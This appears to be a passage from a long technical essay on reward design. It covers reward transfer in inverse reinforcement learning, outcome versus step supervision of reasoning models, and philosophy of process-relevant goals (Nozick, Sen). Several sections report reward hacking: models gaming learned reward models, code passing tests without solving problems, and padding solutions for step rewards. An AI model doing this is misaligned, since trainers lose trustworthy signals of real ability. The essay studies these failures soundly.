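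Fu and colleagues also tested imitation with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could depend only on states. The expert scored 1811.2 and a random policy −988.4. The paper doesn't explain the gap between the two AIRL scores. It may arise because the standard version of the task rewards forward speed and penalizes the force of each action, and a reward on states can't express that penalty. The random policy's score fits this explanation, since flailing on the spot would score about zero without the penalty.

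But the standard ant task also penalizes effort, and there the restriction lowered the score by only 12% (1089.3 against 1238.6). On a third task, a simulated swimmer, it barely lowered the score. So the effort penalty is a plausible part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Rerunning the comparison without the penalty in the true reward would settle the matter, but Fu and colleagues report no such test.

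Economists have a way to infer rewards that depend on actions. If the observer knows the reward for one action in every state, then the expert's behaviour, the transition probabilities and the discount factor determine the rewards for all the other actions. Kang's example is a study of when a bus operator replaces engines, where the reward for replacement is known because the price of a new engine is known. The method doesn't require that rewards depend only on states or that actions have deterministic effects, but someone has to supply the known rewards.

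### When actions have uncertain effects

The statement of Theorem 5.1 covers random transitions, but its proof fails in that case. If an action can lead to several states, the equation above shows only that the *average* of f over next states is the same for every action, not that f is the same in each of those states.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a two-state counterexample to Theorem 5.1. Whatever the agent does, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 otherwise. The true reward is 1 point in state 1. Because the expert's actions have no effect, it acts at random, and the true reward with its sign reversed explains this behaviour perfectly. Both rewards depend only on the state, and the environment is decomposable because either state can lead to both. The theorem therefore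 implies that the reversed reward should transfer to every environment. But in an environment where the agent can choose between staying in state 1 and leaving, an agent following the reversed reward prefers to leave.

Kang states that the proof requires constants to be the only functions f of the state whose average over next states is the same for every action. Fu and colleagues' random problems almost certainly met this condition because they had 16 states and four actions. Comparing the actions gives three equations per state, or 48 in total, which is more than enough to determine f up to a constant.

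AIRL has a second problem when transitions are random, because its score f(s, s′) varies with the next state while the advantage it should match doesn't. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) addresses this by averaging over next states with a learned model of the environment. Kang points out that this lets the score match the advantage but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

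In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose replacing decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. They require P − I, where I is the identity matrix, to have rank one less than the number of states. This doesn't work, because behaviour reveals only comparisons between actions, and P discards these by averaging over the expert's actions. In the two-state environment, with state 1 listed first, both rows of P are (0.25, 0.75). P − I therefore has rank 1, as required, but the reversed reward still fits.

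Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that large random matrices meet the rank condition with high probability. They conclude that AIRL's disappointing transfer results come from noisy training rather than from the framework. That doesn't follow, because the condition isn't sufficient. Their practical advice may still be sound, because they report much better transfer when one training algorithm (PPO) learns the reward and another (SAC) uses it in the new environment.

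### Watching the expert in several environments

A learner can also resolve the ambiguity by watching the expert pursue the same reward in different environments, because a bonus that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment may change it in another. If the learner knows the expert's policy exactly in two suitable environments, it can recover the reward up to a constant, even when the reward depends on actions as well as states.

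With a finite number of demonstrations, it matters how different the environments are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second environment to their example, where the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, or slightly more if the agent takes one particular action in state 0. In principle, any such influence on the next state is enough to rule out the reversed reward. If the influence is tiny, though, the reversed reward nearly fits both experts, and a learner with limited data may settle on it. They measure the difference between environments by an angle θ between the sets of bonuses that each one hides, and prove that the loss in any new environment is at most

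ε / (c · sin²(θ/2))

where ε bounds how far each expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, and c depends on the problem. In practice c can be so small that the guarantee demands a nearly perfect fit. For a learner with only one expert, they prove a weaker result: the reward transfers approximately to environments that are similar enough to the original.

One experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. The learner watched one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, and its reward could depend on actions. The reward was then tested in a south wind, and in a windless grid with the action labels shifted round, a larger version of the vacuum's crossed wires. Transfer to both improved as the training winds got stronger, which made the two training environments more different. So a reward that may depend on actions can still work after the actions are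 rewired if the learner has seen enough variety. Restricting the reward to states reduces the variety the learner needs.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environments to watch demonstrations in. It starts by trying each available environment in turn, then picks the one expected to reveal most about what it hasn't yet learned about the reward. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the old ones, so more demonstrations from the old ones can't reduce it.

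Their experiments include a direct test of whether a reward carries over better than a copied policy. Each method saw 100 demonstrations in random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, and then faced 1,000 new environments. With the most varied training sets, the worst-case losses were:

| Method | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.244 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 0.200 |
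| Reward learned in ten environments, taken in turn | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in ten environments, chosen by the learner from the start | 0.126 |

Learning a reward in a single environment was worse than copying. This counts against the common assumption that any reward carries over to new environments better than copying does, but not against rewards on states, because the learned rewards could depend on actions.

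In a set of 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match one that took the mazes in turn and used 100. It often chose mazes with no solution, where the expert can't reach any goal and wanders about evenly. From this, the learner can infer that the expert has no preference among the non-goal squares.

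## Training language models on final answers or on reasoning steps

A third argument for scoring results is that people can often check a result without knowing the best way to reach it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of chip design. A designer can score a finished layout by its area and power consumption, but scoring each decision along the way would take detailed expertise. Scoring results also leaves the agent free to find methods that nobody taught it, whereas an evaluator who scores steps can reward only those they recognise as good.

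Language models that solve mathematics problems have become the main test of this argument. The model writes out its reasoning and then states an answer. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of the same name, argues for outcome supervision. It says that a model that copies human reasoning can do no better than its human examples and never explores "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways".

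### Is an answer a state?

Formally, the state is all the text so far, and each new step is an action that adds to it, so a final answer is part of a state. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) therefore writes the outcome reward as r(s_T), which depends only on the last state, and the process reward as a sum of r(s_t, a_t) over the steps.

The final state of a language model's solution contains all of the reasoning as well as the answer, because text remains after the model has written it. This differs from a cleaning task, where the clean floor doesn't show how it became clean. A reward based only on the answer therefore leaves out most of the final state.

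A trainer seldom wants the answer itself, and usually has to know it already to score the model's response. The trainer wants a model that can solve problems whose answers nobody has, and right answers are evidence of that ability. They are weaker evidence when the model can easily produce them without it. Guessing is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but almost never when the answer is a three-digit number.

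### From one score to every step

DeepSeek trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without any human-written solutions. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same question.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases, and gives a reward for accuracy. It adds a reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.
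3. The program converts each solution's reward rᵢ into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
4. The update makes every word of a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits on how far the model can move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the required format. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

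Every step in a solution gets the same advantage, whether it is the decisive idea or a pointless detour. Working out which steps deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem. This method relies on averaging over many samples, since good steps should appear in correct solutions more often than bad steps do.

### Labels for steps

Process supervision needs someone to judge the steps. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that was incorrect, or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect. They collected 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions this way.

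Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did a much larger study at OpenAI, *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their annotators labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Both groups used the labels to train a step-level reward model, a second language model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a whole solution. A trainer can use such scores to pick the best of many solutions or to provide rewards in reinforcement learning.

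### Two errors that cancel

The two kinds of scoring can disagree about even a very short solution. Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 15 rolls and sells 20 rolls, and the question is how many are left. Three solutions might look like this:

| First step | Second step | Reward for the answer | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 15 = 60 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 1 | correct, correct |
| 4 × 15 = 50 | 50 − 20 = 40 | 1 | incorrect, incorrect |
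| 4 × 15 = 60 | 60 − 20 = 30 | 0 | correct, incorrect |

In the second solution, the first error makes the count ten rolls too low and the second adds them back. Outcome supervision therefore gives this solution the same reward as the first. If these three solutions made up a whole group, their advantages would be 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The correct multiplication appears in one rewarded solution and one penalised solution, so its advantages add up to −0.71. The incorrect multiplication appears only in a rewarded solution and gets 0.71, so the update would teach the model that 4 × 15 = 50.

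A larger group would normally correct this, because few solutions that start with 50 end with 40. Rewarding lucky answers does lasting damage only if a bad step leads to the right answer about as often as a good step does.

Uesato and colleagues found a case where a model trained on final answers got the right answer despite a false step in its reasoning. The model was asked how many face masks someone uses every two days if they go out three times a day and use two masks each time. It calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the correct answer, 12. The arithmetic is fine, but a pupil couldn't learn much from the explanation.

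### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of the two methods. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They had the model write 96 solutions to each problem for pure outcome supervision, trained it on those with the right answer, and repeated this several times. They trained it to imitate human-written solutions for process supervision. They also used reward models to choose among the imitating model's solutions. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step.

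| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then selection by an outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then selection by a step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The top two rows support the usual summary of the study, that final answers are enough to get right answers but not sound reasoning. However, these rows compare reinforcement with imitation, not two ways of scoring the same solutions. The bottom two rows are closer to that, and there the kind of label made little difference. (The faulty-step rates are also noisy. The 4.4% is an average over raters, and becomes 0.6% if both raters have to see an error and 8.3% if one is enough.)

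The outcome-trained reward model did so well because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where faulty steps are less likely to make the result wrong.

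*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of when this should happen. If a model reasons before it judges an outcome, and its judgements are accurate, its reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct. This holds only if the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome and the model can't predict the outcome from a shortcut in the input. School arithmetic meets both conditions fairly well.

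Lightman and colleagues got a clearer result in favour of step labels. They used models based on GPT-4 and the harder MATH dataset, and tested the reward models without using them to train the model that wrote the solutions. For each test problem, the reward model picked one of many solutions, and a program checked that solution's answer. The step-trained model picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of a representative set of 500 problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

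These two reward models had different training data. The outcome-trained one saw over ten times as many solutions, while the annotators who produced the step labels had concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. So Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, in which their large step-trained model, instead of annotators, labelled identical sets of solutions for training smaller models. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels worked better when the large model supplied them than when a program checked the answer, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. But they still did worse than step labels, so these lucky solutions can't fully explain the advantage of step labels.

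Credit assignment probably explains the rest of the difference. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so learning that one is wrong provides little information. The position of the first error is more informative because, in a wrong solution with 20 steps, it can distinguish 20 cases that a final-answer label treats as the same.

Lightman and colleagues think scale explains the difference from the earlier study, since in their data a small amount of process supervision worked about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Both groups, though, measured success by final answers and let annotators see the right answer while they judged the steps, so the step labels were not independent of the outcome.

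### DeepSeek's choice, and its exceptions

By 2025, DeepSeek had trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by rewarding final answers rather than reasoning steps. During training, its accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its solutions became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of DeepSeek's report, that what matters is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation.

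DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored answers or steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that in large-scale training, the model found ways to get high scores from the reward models without reasoning well, and that retraining the reward models to keep up took a lot of resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that scoring steps is difficult because steps are hard to define in general reasoning and intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness.

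This contradicts Lightman and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Their reward model only had to choose among solutions that another model had written without using its scores. DeepSeek needed a reward model that would stay accurate while another model trained against it for thousands of updates. A reward model that is right about ordinary solutions can still be wrong about solutions that training has selected for scoring highly.

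DeepSeek-R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can find methods its trainers didn't teach, but weaker evidence that it can find methods they didn't know, because the methods it found, checking its work and trying another approach, are ones any mathematics teacher would recommend. Guo and colleagues' results for the later versions don't settle whether human examples hold a model back. The first version that learned from examples of readable reasoning scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which they attribute to the small number of examples, while the finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8%. On a Chinese olympiad, however, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1%, well above the finished model's 78.8%. Human examples restricting the model would explain this gap, but DeepSeek changed several other things between the two versions.

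When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek judged mathematical solutions by their final answers but also rewarded other qualities of the reasoning text. The earlier DeepSeek-R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though this slightly lowered performance. It also used a learned model to check whole responses, including the reasoning, for harmful content.

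### How much information a total contains

The experiments don't settle whether final answers are less informative or current algorithms just use them poorly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) address this question in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for a learner with a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They compare learning from the reward for each step with learning from only the total for each trajectory, and prove that the second requires more trajectories by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, H. People had feared an exponential factor.

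Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, treats them as observed, and then runs any algorithm that learns from step rewards. Errors could cancel, as in the baker's problem. The learner might overrate the first half of a trajectory, underrate the second half and still get the total right.

The proof deals with this by using states where trajectories meet. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out, and the data contain all four combinations. Let the learner's errors be e₁ and e₂ on the routes in, and f₁ and f₂ on the routes out. If all four totals are right, then e₁ + f₁, e₁ + f₂, e₂ + f₁ and e₂ + f₂ are all zero. Then e₁ = e₂ and f₁ = f₂, so the errors don't affect which route looks better.

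The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The outcome is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true reward is among the candidates that the learner considers.
- The data cover each state and action well enough. If a good policy takes some action in half of its runs and the data include it in 5%, the ratio is 10, and the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to the largest such ratio.

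Language models fit the last assumption badly. Their state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word can never reach the same state afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing training on people's preferences, that covering the last state then means covering the entire trajectory. If the data are split evenly between two options at each of 20 steps, a particular solution has a probability of about one in a million, and the ratio for its last state is about a million. In a problem where trajectories merge again after each step, the ratio would be 2. The theorem's guarantee is therefore much weaker for written reasoning than the paper's title suggests.

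Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much more data a learner needs when it sees only the sum of the step rewards instead of each one. To come within ε of the best policy on a task with H steps, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories with totals only, compared with H³/ε² with step rewards. For 20 steps, that is roughly 20 times as much data.

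Ren and Xie also prove that learning from outcomes alone can be much harder when the outcome is not a sum over steps. If success requires all H steps to succeed, no learner that sees only the outcome can guarantee to come within 1/8 of the best success rate with fewer than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 steps. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens only if every switch is in the right position. Someone who is told after the first try which switches were wrong can open it on the second, but someone who is told only whether it opened may have to try about a million combinations. Being told how many switches were right, which is a sum, would let them open it soon by flipping the switches one at a time.

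A learner that chooses its own trajectories can face the same difficulty. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a learner can usually learn efficiently from outcomes, but they also construct a two-step problem where outcome feedback requires exponentially more samples than step feedback. In that problem, the number of samples grows with the complexity of the reward rather than with the number of steps.

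A long calculation is more like the lock than like a sum, since one error usually ruins the answer. DeepSeek's training still worked because its model could already solve some of the problems. If a model solves a question 15% of the time, a group of 16 solutions contains at least one success 93% of the time. If it solves the question 0.1% of the time, this falls to 1.6%, and nearly every group is wasted. Final answers can therefore improve a model on problems it sometimes solves, but they provide almost no useful feedback on problems it practically never solves. Step labels would help most on those problems, but they are also hardest to get there because fewer people can judge the steps.

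### Cheaper step labels, and what they reward

Uesato and colleagues note that a person writes one to four tokens (words or parts of words) to give a final answer and hundreds to give a full solution. To avoid the cost of having people label each step, several groups have tried to derive step labels from outcomes. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the Math-Shepherd system judges a step by having a model continue from it many times and checking how often the continuations reach the right answer.

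This estimates the *value* of having reached that point, so rewarding it at every step can teach the model to linger, as on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. If the chance of success stays at 0.9 throughout, the scores add up to 4.5 for a solution with 5 steps and 18 for one with 20, so the model gets more reward for padding its solution. This may partly explain why step feedback can produce overly long reasoning, as *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns. Human labels can have a similar effect. Early in their project, Lightman and colleagues let annotators build solutions one acceptable step at a time, and often got endless sequences of reasonable remarks that hardly advanced the solution.

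As with the ladder, the remedy is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success. A step that leaves the chance at 0.9 earns nothing, and one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3 loses 0.6. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy, not only the best one, works as a step reward, while its Q-function can lead to a policy that is worse by at least a third of the largest possible return. Multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues do, also avoids rewarding padding, since an extra factor of at most 1 can't raise the product.

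A model can still learn to exploit a learned judge's errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that step-level reward models bring back this weakness, which trainers had removed by replacing learned judges of answers with fixed rules. It proposes checking steps by program as well. Learned judges may also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports a finding that existing step-level reward models typically don't carry over to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

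Checking answers with fixed rules also has limits. The program may measure the wrong thing, as when a model's code passes the tests without solving the problem. Many problems also have no short answer to check. When the task is to prove a theorem, the conclusion is already known, so a model graded only on its final answer could earn full marks by restating it.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek returned to learned judges for this reason, less than a year after rejecting them. The company trained one model to find faults in written proofs, and rewarded another for producing sound proofs and for finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finished. Because the judge sometimes reported faults that weren't there, DeepSeek added a second check on whether the reported faults were real. As the proofs got harder, it spent more computing power on checking them and used the results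 to retrain the judge. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company had said that such retraining took too many resources, but it evidently accepted that demand once checking final answers was no longer enough.

### When the product is the derivation

A proof assistant such as Lean offers a way to check proofs without a learned judge. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, in which the author writes each step so precisely that a program can check whether it follows from what came before. *Step-Wise Formal Verification* gives a small example of this style of proof, for the statement that if A is true, then B implies A:

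1. Assume A.
2. Assume B.
3. A holds, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, by lines 2 and 3.

The checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so two errors can't cancel. It would reject "4 × 15 = 50" whatever came next. Scoring the finished proof therefore gives the same result as scoring its steps for validity, and the trainer no longer has to choose between them. The trainer also doesn't need to know a proof in advance, so the model can find a method that nobody has thought of. When a proof fails, the checker can identify the invalid step, which helps with credit assignment and doesn't require annotators.

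*LeanPRM* uses such step labels to train a judge that reads proofs in ordinary language. The judge extends the benefit of these labels to the much larger body of mathematics not written in Lean, but it is again a learned model that another model could learn to fool.

Even Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If someone translates the problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof of the wrong theorem passes. Lean also accepts valid steps that contribute nothing to the proof, so a trainer who wants short or illuminating proofs has to reward those qualities separately. Lean checks only the finished proof, so a model that tried a hundred bad ideas first gets the same score as one that found the proof immediately. For most purposes, a mathematician would also score them equally.

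## Goals that depend on how a result came about

A voter usually cares how a candidate came to hold office, while a mathematician rarely cares how many bad ideas came before a sound proof. The voter's goal is process-relevant, meaning that two histories ending in the same state can differ in value. We can test a goal for this by describing two such histories to the evaluator and asking whether they prefer one.

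Suppose election officials make up the vote totals instead of counting the votes, but declare the same result that a count would have produced. Most voters would object, even though the right candidate takes office.

If Brown gives Jones a car, or Jones takes it without asking, Jones ends up with the car and Brown without it. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that who is entitled to what depends on which of these happened. Earning £100 and stealing it are a less clear comparison, because the thief's victim is £100 poorer, so the end states differ if they include other people's money. Essential Scholars (2023), in a guide to Nozick's work, gives the example that if Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones, Jones isn't entitled to it. Nozick called principles that ignore this history "end-state principles". They include time-slice principles, which Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, describes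 as assessing a distribution at a given moment.

A surgeon can remove a patient's appendix with the patient's consent, or can wait until the patient is unconscious and operate despite their refusal. Hardly anyone is indifferent between the two cases, even if the patient recovers equally well in both.

The last case is a pupil who hands in a page of correct answers, either worked out or copied. The page is the same either way, but a pupil who worked out the answers can probably solve the next exercise. A teacher who cares only about learning therefore cares about a present state, which is what the pupil now knows. To test whether the teacher also cares how the answers were produced, suppose that two pupils already knew the method equally well and one copied out of laziness. A teacher who still objects to the copying cares about honesty, or about fairness to the rest of the class.

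A single answer of "no, I'm not indifferent" doesn't settle whether a goal depends on how a result came about. Some present fact missing from the state may explain the preference. If adding that fact to the state and repeating the question makes the preference disappear, the state was too narrow. Fraud and theft leave present traces too, such as forged ballots and angry victims, but people seem to object to more than these. Few voters would say that a fraudulent win becomes as good as a fair one once the forger has burned the evidence and everyone has forgotten the fraud.

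### Five ways for the route to matter

Process-relevant goals differ in what the evaluator has to observe.

| What matters | Two histories with the same end | What the score has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden means | Officials count the votes or invent the figures | The forbidden act |
| Required order | The patient signs the consent form before the operation or after it | Which came first |
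| Who did it | A pupil writes the essay or a parent does | The author of the act |
| Value in the activity | A walker climbs to the summit or takes the cable car | The activity itself |
| Harm along the way | A treatment that works is painless or agonising | The states in between |

Harm along the way is the easiest case for state-based evaluation, because a score summed over all states, such as one point per clean square per time step, can include the pain. A designer can often penalise a forbidden means when it happens, if the evaluator can recognise it. A required order, such as the rule that square A must become clean first, is harder because the evaluator needs memory.

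A designer usually wants an action for the sake of something else, but sometimes values the activity itself. For a walker who wants to climb a mountain, climbing is the goal rather than a sign of being at the top, so rewarding the climb is safe.

Real cases often belong in several rows. Operating without consent is a forbidden means, and it is forbidden because the patient didn't agree beforehand.

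### Sen's two kinds of outcome

In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that people should judge justice by what happens to human lives, not only by whether institutions and rules are proper. Sen expects critics to reply that this neglects duties and processes. For example, a good result can come about by accident, and people may then believe that justice has been done.

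Amartya Sen argues that a full description of what happens includes how it happened. He calls the final state alone the culmination outcome. He calls the whole history, which also includes the actions and processes that led to that state, the comprehensive outcome.

Sen's examples fit several rows of the table. A presidential candidate who wants "to win the election fairly" wants a comprehensive outcome. An arbitrary arrest is more than the capture and detention of a person, because its arbitrariness is part of what happened. Deaths in a famine beyond anyone's control and deaths by deliberate starvation are both tragedies, but only the latter are killings. Even a complete list of physical actions may not be enough to distinguish these two cases, since the difference can lie in what someone intended.

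He also discusses the warrior Arjuna, who hesitates before a great battle in the Indian epic *Mahabharata*. Arjuna's adviser Krishna tells him to do his duty and fight, whatever the consequences. Arjuna worries that many people will die, and also that he himself will do much of the killing, often of people he is fond of. Readers often think Arjuna cares only about results, but a count of the dead would leave out his second worry.

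In *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, Qizilbash (2021) adapts another of Sen's examples, in which the worse process leads to the more equal result. Women tend to live longer than men when both are treated equally. Suppose that without discrimination a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71, while discrimination against the woman makes both figures 74. The total is 148 years either way, but the second state is more equal, so someone who looks only at each person's life expectancy would choose discrimination. Sen's discussion of such cases typically implies that avoiding discrimination matters more than equalising life expectancy.

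Whether Sen's view still counts as judging by results depends on the definition. Qizilbash uses "narrow consequentialism" for judging only by culmination outcomes and "broad consequentialism" for judging only by comprehensive outcomes. Sen considers the label "rather uninteresting", but the distinction matters a great deal to someone building an evaluator, because a narrow evaluator needs only the final state, while a broad one also needs a record of how it came about.

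### Killing one to prevent several

Moral constraints are the hardest case for judging by results. Suppose that unless you kill one innocent person, someone else will kill two. Many people believe that you still mustn't kill. Counting each killing as a bad result doesn't explain this, since two killings are worse than one. Nozick dismissed such counting as a "utilitarianism of rights" and proposed that rights are side constraints, or limits on what each person may do that apply even when breaking them once would lead to fewer violations overall.

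Nozick's argument starts from individual choice. People sensibly accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, and a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, treats losses to one person and gains to another in the same way. Nozick replied that there is no "social entity" that makes a sacrifice for its own good, only separate people with their own lives, some of whom get used for the benefit of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that a utilitarian needn't believe in a social entity. They can start from the principle that it is rational to minimise harm wherever it falls, and treat prudence as the special case with only one person. The entry adds that even if gains to some people can't make up for losses to others, Nozick still has to show that imposing such a loss wrongs the victim.

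Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Some try to accommodate constraints within this view rather than reject them, a method called consequentializing. Its best-known defenders include James Dreier and Douglas Portmore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains the method using the example of Abe, who has made a promise.

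The first move is to count the act as part of its outcome. If Abe breaks his promise, the resulting world contains his broken promise, and a consequentialist can rank it lower for that reason. This explains why Abe shouldn't break his promise when everything else is equal, but not why he shouldn't break it to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, since one broken promise is better than two.

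The second move is to give each agent a separate ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the world where he keeps his and the other two break theirs. A bystander has no reason to share this preference. By the same reasoning, you should not kill one person to save two, because your own killing counts for more in your ranking than other people's killings do.

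A mechanical version also works for many theories at once. It ranks the outcome of every act permitted by the theory being copied above the outcome of every alternative that theory forbids. If such a ranking exists, a consequentialist who uses it will agree with the theory in every case.

Consequentializers disagree about what this achieves. Dreier thinks a theory and its consequentialist copy are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, so the dispute between consequentialists and their opponents is unimportant. Portmore thinks consequentialism is independently attractive, because reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Seth Lazar, who isn't a consequentialist, uses the method because it lets him apply decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain.

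The designer of a learning agent is in much the same position as Lazar. The designer can use numbers that lead to the right choices, even though critics of consequentializing may be right that it gets the explanation backwards. They argue that broken promises are bad because it is wrong to break them.

### Where the translation fails

A designer does have to worry about whether suitable numbers exist. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that they sometimes don't. In Brown's model, an agent chooses from a finite set of possible worlds, and a moral theory says which of these choices are right. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of all worlds such that the right choices are always those at the top of the available set. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

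- Which worlds are right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- At least one available world is always right.
- If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, then y is wrong in every situation where x is also available.

Side constraints violate the first condition. Suppose only Ann violates a right in one world, and only Ben does in a second. The constraint requires Ann to choose the second world and Ben to choose the first, so no single ranking of the two worlds fits both choices.

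Theories with moral dilemmas violate the second condition. If violating a right is always wrong, and someone can't avoid violating one right or another, then every option is wrong. But a ranking of finitely many options always has at least one option at the top.

The third condition excludes theories under which an option can be right without being the best. Suppose an option is right if it provides at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative. If three options provide 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option with 80 is wrong and the one with 100 is right. If the third option provides 60 instead of 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the options with 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking can put 80 below 100 in the first situation and level with it in the second.

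Dreier and Portmore would answer the first point by ranking worlds separately for each agent. Brown replies that many rankings would then fit the theory equally well, because how Ann's worlds compare with Ben's never affects anyone's choice, and that nothing would deserve the name "the good". This is a reasonable objection to a claim about the nature of goodness, but it matters little to a designer, who can give each agent its own reward function and never has to compare them. The other two conditions matter more in practice. A numerical score on outcomes can't make every option wrong, and it can't represent "close enough to the best available" unless it also depends on what was available.

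Both sides concede a good deal. Brown says that his definition of consequentialism isn't the only legitimate one. He finds moral dilemmas implausible, and welcomes the result that consequentialism rules them out because it shows that consequentialism isn't empty. S. Andrew Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, sets aside whether every theory has a consequentialist copy and looks for weaknesses elsewhere. On the other side, Dreier doesn't try to copy theories with dilemmas, and argues that such theories are implausible anyway. Another defender, Martin Peterson, would allow A to rank above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option ranks below some other. Rewards can't reproduce this ranking because they are numbers, which can't be ordered in a circle. Portmore doesn't claim to match every verdict, and rejects one if matching it requires an implausible preference.

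The consequentializers' main concession is that the outcome has to include the act and the person who did it. Their success therefore does not support scoring final states. It supports only the empty version of the strong thesis, in which the state may record anything.

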